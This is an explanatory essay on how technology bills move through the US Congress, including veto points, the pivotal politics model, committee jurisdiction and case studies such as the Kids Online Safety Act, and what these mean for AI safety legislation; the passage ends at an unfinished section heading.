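# How Technology Laws Pass the US Congress, How Long They Last, and What Follows for AI Safety Law

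## How a bill becomes law and what an executive order can do

Among the legal forms the federal government can use to set rules for a technology, the best known are the statute, which Congress passes and the president normally signs, and the executive order, a president's written direction to the executive branch. A president can issue or revoke an executive order with one signature, while passing or repealing a statute takes majorities in both chambers of Congress and usually a supermajority in the Senate.

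President Joe Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) safety on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Trump could not have revoked the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Congress enacted inside a defense bill in January 2021, because only another act of Congress can repeal it. Biden's order required developers of certain powerful AI models to report to the government on training and testing, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own nonpartisan research staff. The 2021 act, by contrast, mostly set up offices, committees and research programs, so companies had little reason to fight it.

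### From introduction to signature

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, although members sometimes do so at the president's request. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual next steps and notes that many bills skip or reorder some of them. In the House, the Speaker sends the bill to every committee responsible for a subject it covers and names one as the lead. The Senate normally sends it only to the committee responsible for its main subject.

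Most bills stop in committee. A committee receives far more bills than it can work on, and its chair, who comes from the majority party, picks the few that get a hearing or a markup. At a hearing, witnesses comment on the bill. At a markup, members vote on amendments and then decide by majority vote whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote, so the chair's decision to schedule one is usually the bigger hurdle.

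A bill that clears committee goes onto a calendar, a list of bills the chamber may take up. Many sit there until they expire. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (The Sentinel, 2026) found that no general federal framework for AI had left committee in either chamber by mid-August, so whatever had moved by then was fairly narrow.

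The House has two main ways of voting on a bill. Most bills come up under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority of those voting. House leaders use it for bills that hardly anyone opposes. For a contested bill, they ask the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of thirteen seats, to write a special rule that sets the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. Once the House adopts that rule, a simple majority can pass the bill.

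The Senate has no equivalent device. Its rules don't limit debate on most questions, so a minority can filibuster, or hold off the final vote by refusing to let debate end. The Senate can end debate through a vote called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if 60 agree, at most 30 more hours of consideration follow. The Senate then votes on the bill itself, which needs a simple majority. Because senators can also debate the motion to take up the bill, supporters may need to find 60 votes twice. The Senate often skips these steps by unanimous consent, which requires that no senator object. A budget procedure called reconciliation also lets certain bills pass without a 60-vote step, but its limits on content rule out most regulation.

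| Step | Votes needed if every seat is filled and everyone votes |
|---|---|
| House passage under a special rule | 218 of 435 |
| House passage under suspension of the rules | 290 of 435 |
| Senate cloture | 60 of 100 |
| Senate passage | 51 of 100, or 50 plus the vice president |
| Overriding a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate |

Absences lower every number in the table except the one for cloture. Cloture requires the votes of three-fifths of all sitting senators, so a vote of 59 to 0 fails.

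Both chambers must then agree to identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one passed. Otherwise they send amended versions back and forth or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group from both chambers that negotiates a single text neither chamber can amend. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the finished bill or veto it. If the president does neither, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the bill's return, in which case it dies. Congress rarely overrides a veto, so its leaders settle most disputes with the president before the final votes.

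All of this has to happen within one Congress, the two-year period that starts in January after each House election. A bill that has not become law by the end of that period expires, even if one chamber passed it unanimously. Its sponsor can introduce the same text again, but it gets a new number and goes back to a committee. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of the eleven AI bills still on a calendar that day will expire.

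### How many bills get through

Very few bills become law. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, an online database, shows 17,823 measures introduced in the 117th Congress (2021–2022) and 365 completed, or about 2 percent. For the 118th (2023–2024), it shows 19,315 introduced and 275 completed, or 1.4 percent. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) called the 118th by far the least productive Congress since at least the 1980s, measured by bills signed into law.

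The 119th may end up lower still. By mid-March 2026, fourteen and a half months in, members had introduced 14,273 measures and enacted 79, according to the Pennsylvania news site TribLive, which used a public database. That is about half of one percent, but partial counts understate the final rate because so many laws pass in a Congress's closing months. The legislative data service Legis1 counted 101 laws after 534 days, in June 2026, and thought the 119th might yet overtake its predecessor. Its own figures make that look doubtful. Congresses since 2003 have nearly doubled their totals between that point and the end, and doubling 101 gives about 200, well short of the 274 laws that Legis1 credits to the 118th.

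These percentages make Congress look more obstructive than it is. LegiScan's totals appear to include resolutions that could never become law. Members often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, and only one copy can be enacted. Some bills are little more than gestures. In March 2023, Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona introduced 521 funding bills in a single day, and none went any further. The largest distortion comes from proposals that pass as part of other bills but are counted as failures. The University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* reports a finding by the Center for Effective Lawmaking that hundreds of proposals from the 118th Congress became law in larger packages.

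AI bills are harder to count because researchers define them differently. The Congressional Research Service found that members had introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, and that Congress had enacted fewer than 30 by May 2025. Nearly half of those enacted were AI provisions in appropriations or defense legislation. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 25 federal AI laws between 2016 and 2025, with a large package counted as one law regardless of how many AI provisions it contained. State legislatures passed 150 AI laws in 2025 alone.

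Counts for single Congresses vary even more. Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found at least 75 AI bills in the 117th Congress, six of which were enacted. That rate of 8 percent is about four times the rate for measures in general. For the 119th, Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* counted 145 AI bills by February 2026, one of which had passed. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which doesn't cover every bill, still listed only one enacted bill in August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which targets intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

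The 8 percent and under 1 percent figures aren't directly comparable, because Harris included bills that merely contained AI provisions. A count that finds only one law in the 119th Congress has to leave out the annual defense act passed in December 2025. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes how that act set terms for how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. An AI bill therefore has a very low chance of passing on its own. The chance that some of its text becomes law is higher, but nobody seems to have measured well by how much.

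### Authorizing a program and paying for it

A statute can be in force and still do very little for lack of money. Congress creates programs and funds them through separate kinds of law. An authorization creates or continues a program or agency and may name a sum that Congress could spend on it. An appropriation lets the agency draw money from the Treasury, usually for a single fiscal year, and the Constitution forbids spending without one. If Congress authorizes $100 million, the agency can't spend any of it until a later bill, written by different committees, appropriates some or all of the sum.

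The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 shows how a program could lose its funding without Congress repealing the section of law that created it. The act created regional technology grants at the National Science Foundation and the Economic Development Administration, and both agencies made awards. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service described future support for the grants as unclear. Trump's proposed budget for fiscal 2026 would have abolished the Economic Development Administration and cut the National Science Foundation's $9.06 billion budget by $4.70 billion.

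A president's budget is only a proposal, however, and Congress mostly ignored this one. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a bipartisan funding package that left out most of the proposed science cuts. The package included at least $55 million for AI measurement work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards laboratory, and up to $10 million for that agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Those sums cover one fiscal year, so supporters of the work have to secure funding again every year.

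### Four instruments, from strongest to weakest

Congress makes a **statute** with the president's signature or by overriding a veto. A statute can bind companies, individuals, states, federal agencies and the president. A later Congress can repeal or amend it through the same process, and courts can strike it down if it violates the Constitution. It secures only what its text specifies. The AI in Government Act of 2020, for example, required the White House budget office to issue a memorandum to agencies on their use of AI, but left most of the contents to whoever held the White House. The office issued one in March 2024 under Biden and replaced it in April 2025 under Trump.

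A federal agency writes an **agency rule** using power that a statute has given it. Normally the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final version with its reasons, which often takes more than a year. The rule binds private companies as firmly as the statute does, but judges can void a rule that goes beyond the statute. To withdraw a rule, the agency generally has to repeat this process and give reasons that will hold up in court. A 1996 law also lets Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majority if the president agrees. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2025, no federal law gave any agency broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI, so agencies mostly used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

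The president issues an **executive order** alone, and it binds the executive branch. It can impose requirements on private companies only through a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A president who wants to go further than existing statutes allow has to ask Congress. Any later president can revoke an order, Congress can override it by statute, and courts can block it. Tech Policy Press reported that many governors and lawmakers in both parties questioned the legal basis of Trump's December 2025 order pressing states to pull back on AI regulation.

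A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise by a company, often made at the government's invitation. Seven AI developers made such commitments at the White House in July 2023. The company decides how far to follow its promise and can drop it without anyone's permission. However, the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, can pursue a business whose public promises mislead consumers, though this power doesn't let it require a business to make promises.

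This ranking reflects each instrument's legal force and how hard it is to undo, not how much it requires. According to the Congressional Research Service, much of the AI legislation proposed in the 118th and 119th Congresses would have had agencies develop voluntary guidelines or had companies report on evaluations they ran themselves. A bill that called for voluntary guidelines could win every vote in the table above and still leave an AI company free to ignore the guidelines.

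## Veto points: who can stop a technology bill

A technology bill can fail even when most members of both chambers support it, because it must pass several veto points, which are stages where a single person or group can stop it. The president's veto is the best-known example, though few bills get that far.

Some veto points come from the Constitution or a chamber's rules. A committee chair can refuse to schedule a markup, the Speaker can keep a bill off the House floor, 41 senators can defeat cloture, and the president can veto the finished bill.

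Other veto points rest mostly on custom. Any senator may move to take up a bill, but in practice only the majority leader does so, and the leader can end a bill without giving a reason by never scheduling a vote. In both chambers, majority party leaders also tend to keep bills off the floor when most of their own members oppose them. A single senator can also place a hold, notifying party leaders that the senator will object to unanimous consent. The majority leader can get past a hold through cloture, but that can take a week or more of floor time, and few bills are worth that much time.

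Republican senators used objections of this kind in September 2026 to block attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Fast-tracking a bill in the Senate normally means asking for unanimous consent, so we can infer very little from these objections about how many senators opposed the bills.

| Veto point | Who can use it | Main way round it |
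|---|---|---|
| House or Senate committee | The chair | Adding the text to another bill |
| House floor schedule | The Speaker | A discharge petition, by which 218 members force a vote |
| Senate floor schedule | The majority leader | Adding the text to another bill |
| Hold | Any senator | Cloture |
| Cloture | 41 senators | Reconciliation, for some budget measures |
| Signature | The president | Two-thirds of those voting in each chamber |

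Most of these workarounds are hard to use. A discharge petition, for example, usually requires some members of the majority to defy their leaders in public.

### The pivotal politics model

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued that the deciding vote on a bill usually belongs to the member who makes it possible to end a filibuster or the member who makes it possible to override a veto, rather than the member who completes a simple majority. He calls the first two the filibuster pivot and the veto pivot.

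The model places each member on a line according to the policy that member likes best. The existing policy and the proposed bill are also points on the line, and each member votes for whichever is nearer to their own position. Lecture slides from the University of Georgia show the order of moves: the median member proposes a bill, the chamber votes on cloture, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and the chamber can try to override a veto. The president is usually near one end of the line (Nyhan 2010).

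Suppose 100 senators are numbered from 1, who wants the strictest regulation of some technology, to 100, who wants the least, and each senator's number also marks their favorite policy. The president's favorite policy is at 100. The median senator would like to move every policy to about 50.

When the president opposes stricter regulation, a bill to tighten it needs 67 Senate votes to override the veto. If senators are numbered from the most supportive of regulation (1) to the least (100), the last vote the bill's supporters need is that of senator 67, who is called the veto pivot. A bill to loosen regulation needs only the 60 votes for cloture, because the president will sign it. Its supporters count from senator 100 down, so the last vote they need is that of senator 41, the filibuster pivot.

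| Existing policy | Proposed bill | Votes for the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 69 | Becomes law, over a veto if necessary |
| 75 | 50 | 62 | Survives cloture, dies by veto |
| 75 | 60 | 67 | Becomes law, over a veto if necessary |
| 60 | 50 | 54 | Fails cloture |
| 45 | 50 | 53 | Fails cloture, though the president would sign |

The votes come from finding the halfway point between the policy and the bill. With the existing policy at 75 and a bill at 50, the halfway point is 62.5, so senators 1 to 62 vote yes. That is enough to end a filibuster and five too few to override a veto. If the sponsors weaken the bill to 60, the halfway point moves to 67.5 and senator 67 joins them. (In the first and fourth rows, one senator sits exactly halfway and doesn't count as a yes.)

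Suppose the 100 senators are numbered by the policy they prefer, from strictest (1) to loosest (100), and the president would veto any stricter bill. Congress then cannot change a policy that lies anywhere from 41 to 67, a range Krehbiel calls the gridlock interval. A stricter bill would lose senator 67, whose vote is needed to override the veto, and a looser one would lose senator 41, whose vote is needed to end a filibuster. A policy at 60 therefore stays in place even though 54 senators would prefer one at 50.

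The interval also depends on who is president. If voters replaced this president with one who stood at 1, the pivots would become senators 34 and 60. Congress could then change policies from 61 to 67, even with the same senators.

Course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give two further predictions: moderate policies are the hardest to change, and gridlock can occur even when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. The second was Krehbiel's main objection to the popular view that divided government causes gridlock.

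A new technology with no federal rules sits near 100 on this line, well outside the gridlock interval. Under the model, Congress should therefore be able to pass at least a moderate bill, but it often passes nothing. Perhaps senators want much less regulation than their speeches suggest, or perhaps the model is wrong to assume that whatever the median member proposes will get a vote.

### Veto players and agenda control

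In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis built a theory that covers parliaments as well as Congress. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The US Constitution creates three: the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their preferences are further apart and, usually, when the members of each group agree more with one another.

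How hard a bill is to pass depends on the veto players' positions as well as their number. If policy positions fall along a single line and the Senate is between the House and the president, any change that both the House and the president prefer will also suit the Senate, so the Senate adds no obstacle. Tsebelis also considers it important who writes the proposal, because several bills may be acceptable to every veto player and the writer chooses among them.

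In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that the majority party in the House works like a cartel. Its members give their leaders and committee chairs control of the schedule, and in return the leaders block bills that would pass but divide the party. Their main evidence is that bills rarely pass the House when most majority-party members vote against them.

In the numerical example, suppose the majority party consists of senators 48 to 100. The bill that would move policy from 90 to 50 has 69 supporters, including only 22 of the majority party's 53 members. Krehbiel would expect that bill to become law. But if the majority party had the sort of control that Cox and McCubbins describe in the House, its leaders would never schedule the vote.

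Krehbiel replies that members of a party tend to want similar things anyway, so a party that votes together may not be controlling its members, and that a real majority could take the schedule away from its leaders if it cared enough. Voting records can't easily settle this, because a bill that leaders block produces no vote to study. Some statistical studies of roll-call votes have found little support for either theory. Research on postwar lawmaking has found that both of Krehbiel's pivots matter, although the filibuster pivot explains little before the 1970s.

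In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee found that most new laws, including many that the majority party had made a priority, still attract substantial support from the minority party. Majority parties also failed on a large share of their own priorities, often because their members disagreed with one another.

This fits Krehbiel's prediction of large, bipartisan coalitions and is evidence against the idea that a majority party can simply pass what it wants. It is much weaker evidence against Cox and McCubbins, because they claim mainly that the majority can block bills, and a study of enacted laws leaves out the bipartisan bills that never got a vote. Both findings can be true of a technology bill, which will probably need votes from the other party and will also need the majority's leaders to let it through.

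### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest online platforms, such as Google and Amazon, from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in October 2021. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16–6 in January 2022. All the committee's Democrats and five of its Republicans voted yes, according to The Intercept's *Chuck Schumer "Working Closely With Senator Klobuchar" to Whip Votes* (2022).

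The bill never reached the Senate floor. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer told its advocates that he would not hold a vote until 60 senators, the number needed for cloture, had committed to support it. The Senate was split 50–50, so even a united Democratic caucus would have needed ten Republicans. At first sight the case supports Krehbiel, because Schumer estimated where the filibuster pivot stood and didn't waste floor time on a losing vote.

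But a leader who asks for 60 promises in advance sets a higher bar than cloture does. The Intercept argued that senators would find it much easier to withhold a private promise than to side with Google and Amazon in a public vote. The committee's votes give that argument some support, because several Democrats had expressed concerns about this bill or a companion bill on app stores, then voted for both. If the 39 Republicans outside the committee had split as the eleven on it did, about 18 would have voted yes. With the five from the committee and a united Democratic caucus, the bill would have had well over 60 votes.

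That estimate is almost certainly too generous. The bill had only 12 cosponsors in April 2022. Some senators who voted yes in committee may have wanted changes before the floor, and a group backed by Meta, along with lobbying groups funded by Amazon and Google, was running a seven-figure advertising campaign against it. Nobody can know how the vote would have gone, which is part of why this veto point is so useful to a bill's opponents. They could stop this bill without winning a vote or making undecided senators cast one.

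Cox and McCubbins's theory, developed for the House, doesn't fit this case well either. All the Democrats on the committee supported the bill, and there is no good evidence that most Democrats in the full Senate opposed it. A leader can apparently hold back a bill even when only a minority of the party opposes it.

The House Judiciary Committee had approved a similar bill 24–20 in 2021. Klobuchar tried again in 2023, but the Senate committee didn't take up the bill, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). In June 2026 she and Grassley, by then the committee's chair, introduced a third version. It covers companies that have at least $175 billion in average annual revenue and reach about a third of the US public. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices* says the new text would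 not let enforcers dictate AI development or product design. Technology industry groups announced their opposition before the sponsors formally introduced the bill.

Other technology bills have passed one chamber and died because the other never scheduled a vote. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, passed the House in 2024. It never got a Senate vote, according to Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group.

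### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act got much further. Its central provision, a duty of care, would have required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, far above the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and the 67 needed to override a veto. Republican leaders in the House raised free speech concerns, and the bill expired in January 2025 without a House vote.

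Under a model of the Senate alone, this bill would have passed. Its failure makes sense if we treat the House as a separate veto player whose leaders control its schedule. It's less clear that the leaders were protecting their party in the way Cox and McCubbins describe, because the House never voted on the bill and we don't know how most House Republicans would have voted.

In the next Congress, the House wrote its own bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee combined twelve proposals into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, and approved it on a party-line vote in March 2026. The committee's leaders from both parties then negotiated a compromise, which the House passed on June 29 by 267–117, eleven votes more than the two-thirds majority required under suspension of the rules. Speaker Mike Johnson's office called the bill "landmark legislation" in *House Passes KIDS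 Act to Protect Children, Teens Online* (2026). Johnson had also been Speaker in 2024, when the Senate's bill did not pass the House.

Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House bill would require "reasonable policies" against threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol. The bill contains no duty of care, and that omission turned some of the most committed supporters of child safety legislation against it. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported before the vote that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a lead sponsor of the Senate bill, had called the House text "dead in the Senate". Free speech groups also opposed the House bill, because they thought it already gave the government too much power over how people communicate.

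The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act on August 5, 2026. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) described the vote as setting up negotiations with the House. The committee approved related bills the same day, including privacy safeguards and family accounts for AI chatbots. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) identified the legal duty on companies as the main difference between the chambers.

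The chambers do not appear to have resolved that difference by early December. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a narrower proposal that senators had meanwhile put into an amendment to their version of the FY2027 NDAA, the annual defense policy bill. The proposal would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. The article also mentions a bill on AI-generated intimate images that the Senate passed in January and the House had still not taken up by mid-November. All these bills expire if Congress does not finish them by January 3, 2027.

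Large majorities in both chambers have voted for some kind of child safety law, but Congress still hasn't enacted one. Some senators would rather keep the existing law than accept the House's weaker standard, partly because critics fear it would shield companies from lawsuits. A bill can therefore lose supporters of regulation as it becomes more moderate. Krehbiel's model, which places all policies on a single line, allows for this only if those supporters think the "moderate" bill would regulate less than existing law does.

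### How a veto threat changes a bill

In the worked example, the sponsors moved their bill from 50 to 60 because senator 67 would otherwise have upheld a veto. The president didn't have to veto the bill. If the sponsors know the president's position, they make the concession while drafting, and the finished bill may pass with no visible conflict.

Presidents can influence a bill before it reaches them by announcing their objections early. The White House budget office sends Congress written statements on pending bills, which can warn that advisers would recommend a veto. Sponsors must then change the text, drop the bill or try to win the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Presidents have vetoed more than 2,500 bills, and Congress has overridden fewer than 5 percent of those vetoes, according to House records cited by Defense One (2021).

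The number of vetoes is a poor measure of a president's influence, because a president who never vetoes a bill might be getting every change they ask for or might agree with Congress already.

The defense bill for fiscal 2021 is a rare case in which Congress refused to give way to the president. Trump wanted it to repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Congress left the repeal out and passed the bill 335–78 in the House and 84–13 in the Senate. Trump vetoed it on December 23, 2020. He also objected to a provision renaming military bases that honored Confederate leaders, but Congress overrode the veto (Axios, *Congress overrides Trump's veto of defense spending bill*, 2021).

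The House overrode the veto on December 28 by 322–87, and the Senate followed on January 1 by 81–13. With 409 House members voting, an override needed 273 votes, so supporters had 49 to spare. House Republican leader Kevin McCarthy had suggested that many of his members would switch sides after a veto, according to Coffee or Die, a military news site. But yes votes fell by only 13 from the House vote before the veto, and more than 100 Republicans voted to override, The Washington Times (2020) reported. The bill contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act.

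Many members who voted to override Trump's veto agreed with him that Section 230 needed changing but objected to doing it through a defense bill. Senator Jim Inhofe, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, said that Congress could deal with the issue in "another legislative vehicle".

An AI bill would probably not fare as well against a veto as the 2021 defense bill did. That bill carried military pay and programs that members of both parties wanted, Congress had passed such a bill 59 years in a row, and Trump had less than three weeks left in office when the Senate voted. A standalone AI safety bill would have none of those advantages, so the override is weaker evidence about technology regulation than about defense bills.

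### Has the 60-vote rule changed?

As of December 2026, the Senate still needs 60 votes to end debate on most legislation (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). In 2025, Republicans weakened the minority's powers in two narrower ways, neither of which lowered the threshold for an ordinary bill. In May they used the 1996 law on canceling agency rules to undo federal waivers for California's vehicle emissions standards, although the Senate's parliamentarian had advised that the law didn't apply. In September they began letting the Senate confirm many lower-level nominees in a single vote.

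In July 2026, Trump pressed Senate Republicans, who held 53 seats, to abolish the filibuster so that they could pass a voting bill, according to *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate* (Phillips, 2026). Majority Leader John Thune refused to promise this, saying, "The votes are not there to do it," according to *Thune Says Votes Aren't There for Filibuster Change* (Hannity Staff, 2026).

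Democrats, who will hold 56 seats from January, now face the same question. A simple majority can end the 60-vote requirement by overruling the Senate's presiding officer on a point of procedure, a maneuver known as the nuclear option. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Expand Democracy, reports that Democrats could lose five of their own votes and still succeed, and lists four members of their caucus who publicly oppose abolition. Exceptions for certain kinds of bills seem to have wider support.

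Abolishing the filibuster would help supporters of strict technology regulation less than they might expect. In the worked example, it would move the filibuster pivot from senator 41 to senator 50, shrinking the gridlock interval to senators 50 through 67. This would open to change only policies that the president wants to loosen. A bill for stricter rules would still need senator 67's vote if the president opposed it. But if the president were willing to sign the bill, it would need 51 votes instead of 60.

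## Committee jurisdiction: who writes the text

A committee chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a markup, so a bill's chances depend heavily on which chair receives it. The committee also does most of the writing. Its members can replace a bill's entire text at markup, and the full chamber usually starts from the version they approved. A committee's authority over a subject is called its jurisdiction. Neither chamber's rules give any committee jurisdiction over AI as such, so several can claim it.

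### How a bill reaches a committee

House Rule X lists the subjects each standing committee handles. These are broad policy areas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, so more than one committee can often claim part of a bill. For example, the Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles road construction, while the Energy and Commerce Committee handles car safety.

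The House parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, decides in practice which committees receive each House bill, though the power formally belongs to the Speaker. Members can argue their case to the parliamentarian when a bill's text is ambiguous. The committee responsible for the main subject becomes the primary committee, and others may receive additional referrals. Each committee gets the whole bill but is supposed to act only on the parts within its jurisdiction. Once the primary committee has finished, the Speaker usually gives the others a deadline and takes the bill away from any that miss it. These additional committees can delay a bill or demand changes to it. The primary committee can kill a bill by not acting on it, because it rarely faces a deadline.

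Senate Rule XXV has a similar list, but another Senate rule sends each bill to the one committee responsible for its predominant subject. Senators can send a bill to two committees by unanimous consent, though they seldom do. Small drafting choices can determine which subject predominates. In 2025, Schumer and two colleagues introduced a bill directing the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle data about people's brains. It went to the Commerce Committee, which oversees that agency. If they had assigned the study to the National Institutes of Health instead, the bill would probably have gone to the health committee.

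### How committees win new subjects

*Turf Wars* (1997), by the political scientist David King, examines how committees gain jurisdiction over subjects that the rules don't mention. King distinguished statutory jurisdiction, which the chamber writes into its rules, from common law jurisdiction, which builds up through bill referrals much as case law builds up through court decisions. He studied mainly the House, especially its Commerce Committee. He found that committees gained most new subjects through referrals, and that major reforms of the rules mostly formalized jurisdiction that referrals had already settled.

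When a new technology fits nothing in Rule X, a member who wants it for a particular committee can hold hearings on it there, then draft a bill that emphasizes subjects the committee already handles. The parliamentarian compares the bill with earlier ones and picks the closest match. That referral becomes a precedent for the next bill of the same kind, even if it was a mistake, unless someone corrects it.

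Other evidence fits King's account. In *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*, a Congressional Research Service report, Schneider (2005) explained that most of Rule X came from nineteenth- and twentieth-century precedents that Congress codified in 1946. *House Committee Referrals*, a House Rules Committee guide, lists a committee's part in earlier House–Senate negotiations among the informal grounds for sending it a bill. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service report says the Speaker and parliamentarian may also consider which committees the sponsor sits on.

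When a bill becomes law, the House presumes that later amendments to that law belong to the committee where the bill originated. The first committee to get a major AI safety law enacted would therefore have a strong claim to write its revisions, perhaps for decades. This gives each chair a reason to want the first law to come from their own committee, and some reason to resist a good bill from another.

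### Where AI bills go

The *AI Primer for Congress* (2025, updated May 2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, lists the committees that deal with AI. The table below mostly follows it.

| Subject of the bill | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Research and technical standards | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
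| Lawsuits, copyright and antitrust | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Intelligence agencies' use | Intelligence | Intelligence |

The Senate Commerce Committee handles issues that the House divides between the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, so its chair probably has more influence over AI legislation than any House chair. Republican Ted Cruz of Texas has chaired the committee since 2025. Maria Cantwell of Washington, its top Democrat, is in line to take over in January.

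Export controls fall under committees with different specialties in the House and Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the president require export licenses for AI systems that pose national security risks. In the Senate, export controls belong to the Banking Committee, where they compete for time with mortgages and bank regulation. Supporters of a bill like this have to persuade two groups of members who otherwise work on largely different issues.

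### One safety duty, several committees

Suppose a senator wants to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The senator could write this requirement into law in at least five ways.

| Form of the duty | Senate committee | Lead House committee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
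| Consumer rule enforced by the Federal Trade Commission | Commerce | Energy and Commerce | Suits harm to users better than harm to strangers |
| Right to sue developers for damage | Judiciary | Judiciary | Works mostly after the harm |
| Federal testing standards | Commerce | Science | Companies can usually ignore them |
| Condition on military contracts | Armed Services | Armed Services | Covers only what the military buys |
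| Export license | Banking | Foreign Affairs | Leaves out releases inside the United States |

The consumer route suits a bill about how a product affects its users. Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz took it with the CHATBOT Act, which would make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots. The bill would also limit manipulative features and ban ads targeted at minors, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The route is a worse fit for a duty to test for biological weapons. The Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices depends on injury to consumers, and most victims of an engineered virus would never have used the model. The commission also has few people who could judge a biosecurity test. Congress could give it new powers and staff, but that would amount to creating a second regulator within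 an agency designed for another purpose.

A liability bill doesn't need a regulator or an annual budget. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, who both sit on the Judiciary Committee, proposed one in September 2025 that would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company some reason to test its models even if no law specifies the tests. Liability works less well for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and victims would have to prove that the model contributed to the harm.

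A bill that sets federal testing standards is the easiest kind of AI safety bill to get through committee. The Senate Commerce and House Science committees both approved bills in 2024 that would have written the government's AI testing institute into statute. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the institute, has no general power to make companies use its tests. A sponsor who chooses this route may therefore get a law that places no duty on companies.

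National security proposals can go to different committees. The Armed Services committees write the annual defense bill, so a condition on military contracts has a good chance of enactment, though other committees' chairs usually have to clear additions to the bill. A developer that didn't sell to the military could ignore that condition. A bill about threats to the public might go to the homeland security committees instead. The Future of Life Institute links the Senate's homeland security committee to the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would require developers to evaluate and guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. That requirement is very close to the duty in this example, but the institute lists only hearings for the committee's House counterpart.

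Which committee gets a bill can also depend on which existing law it amends. A bill that wrote Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers into the Defense Production Act would probably go to Senate Banking and House Financial Services, neither of which has much experience with AI safety.

A sponsor could combine several of these versions in one bill. In the House, each addition may bring in another committee. In the Senate, an addition may change the bill's predominant subject and send the whole bill to a different chair. *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* (Oleszek 2007) found that these conflicts can stall a bill, and described ways to settle them at stages from the first draft to the special rule for floor debate. The simplest is to leave out whatever would bring in a second committee. This saves time, but the sponsor may have to give up an enforcement power or a source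 of money that the bill needs.

### Forums, a roadmap and a task force

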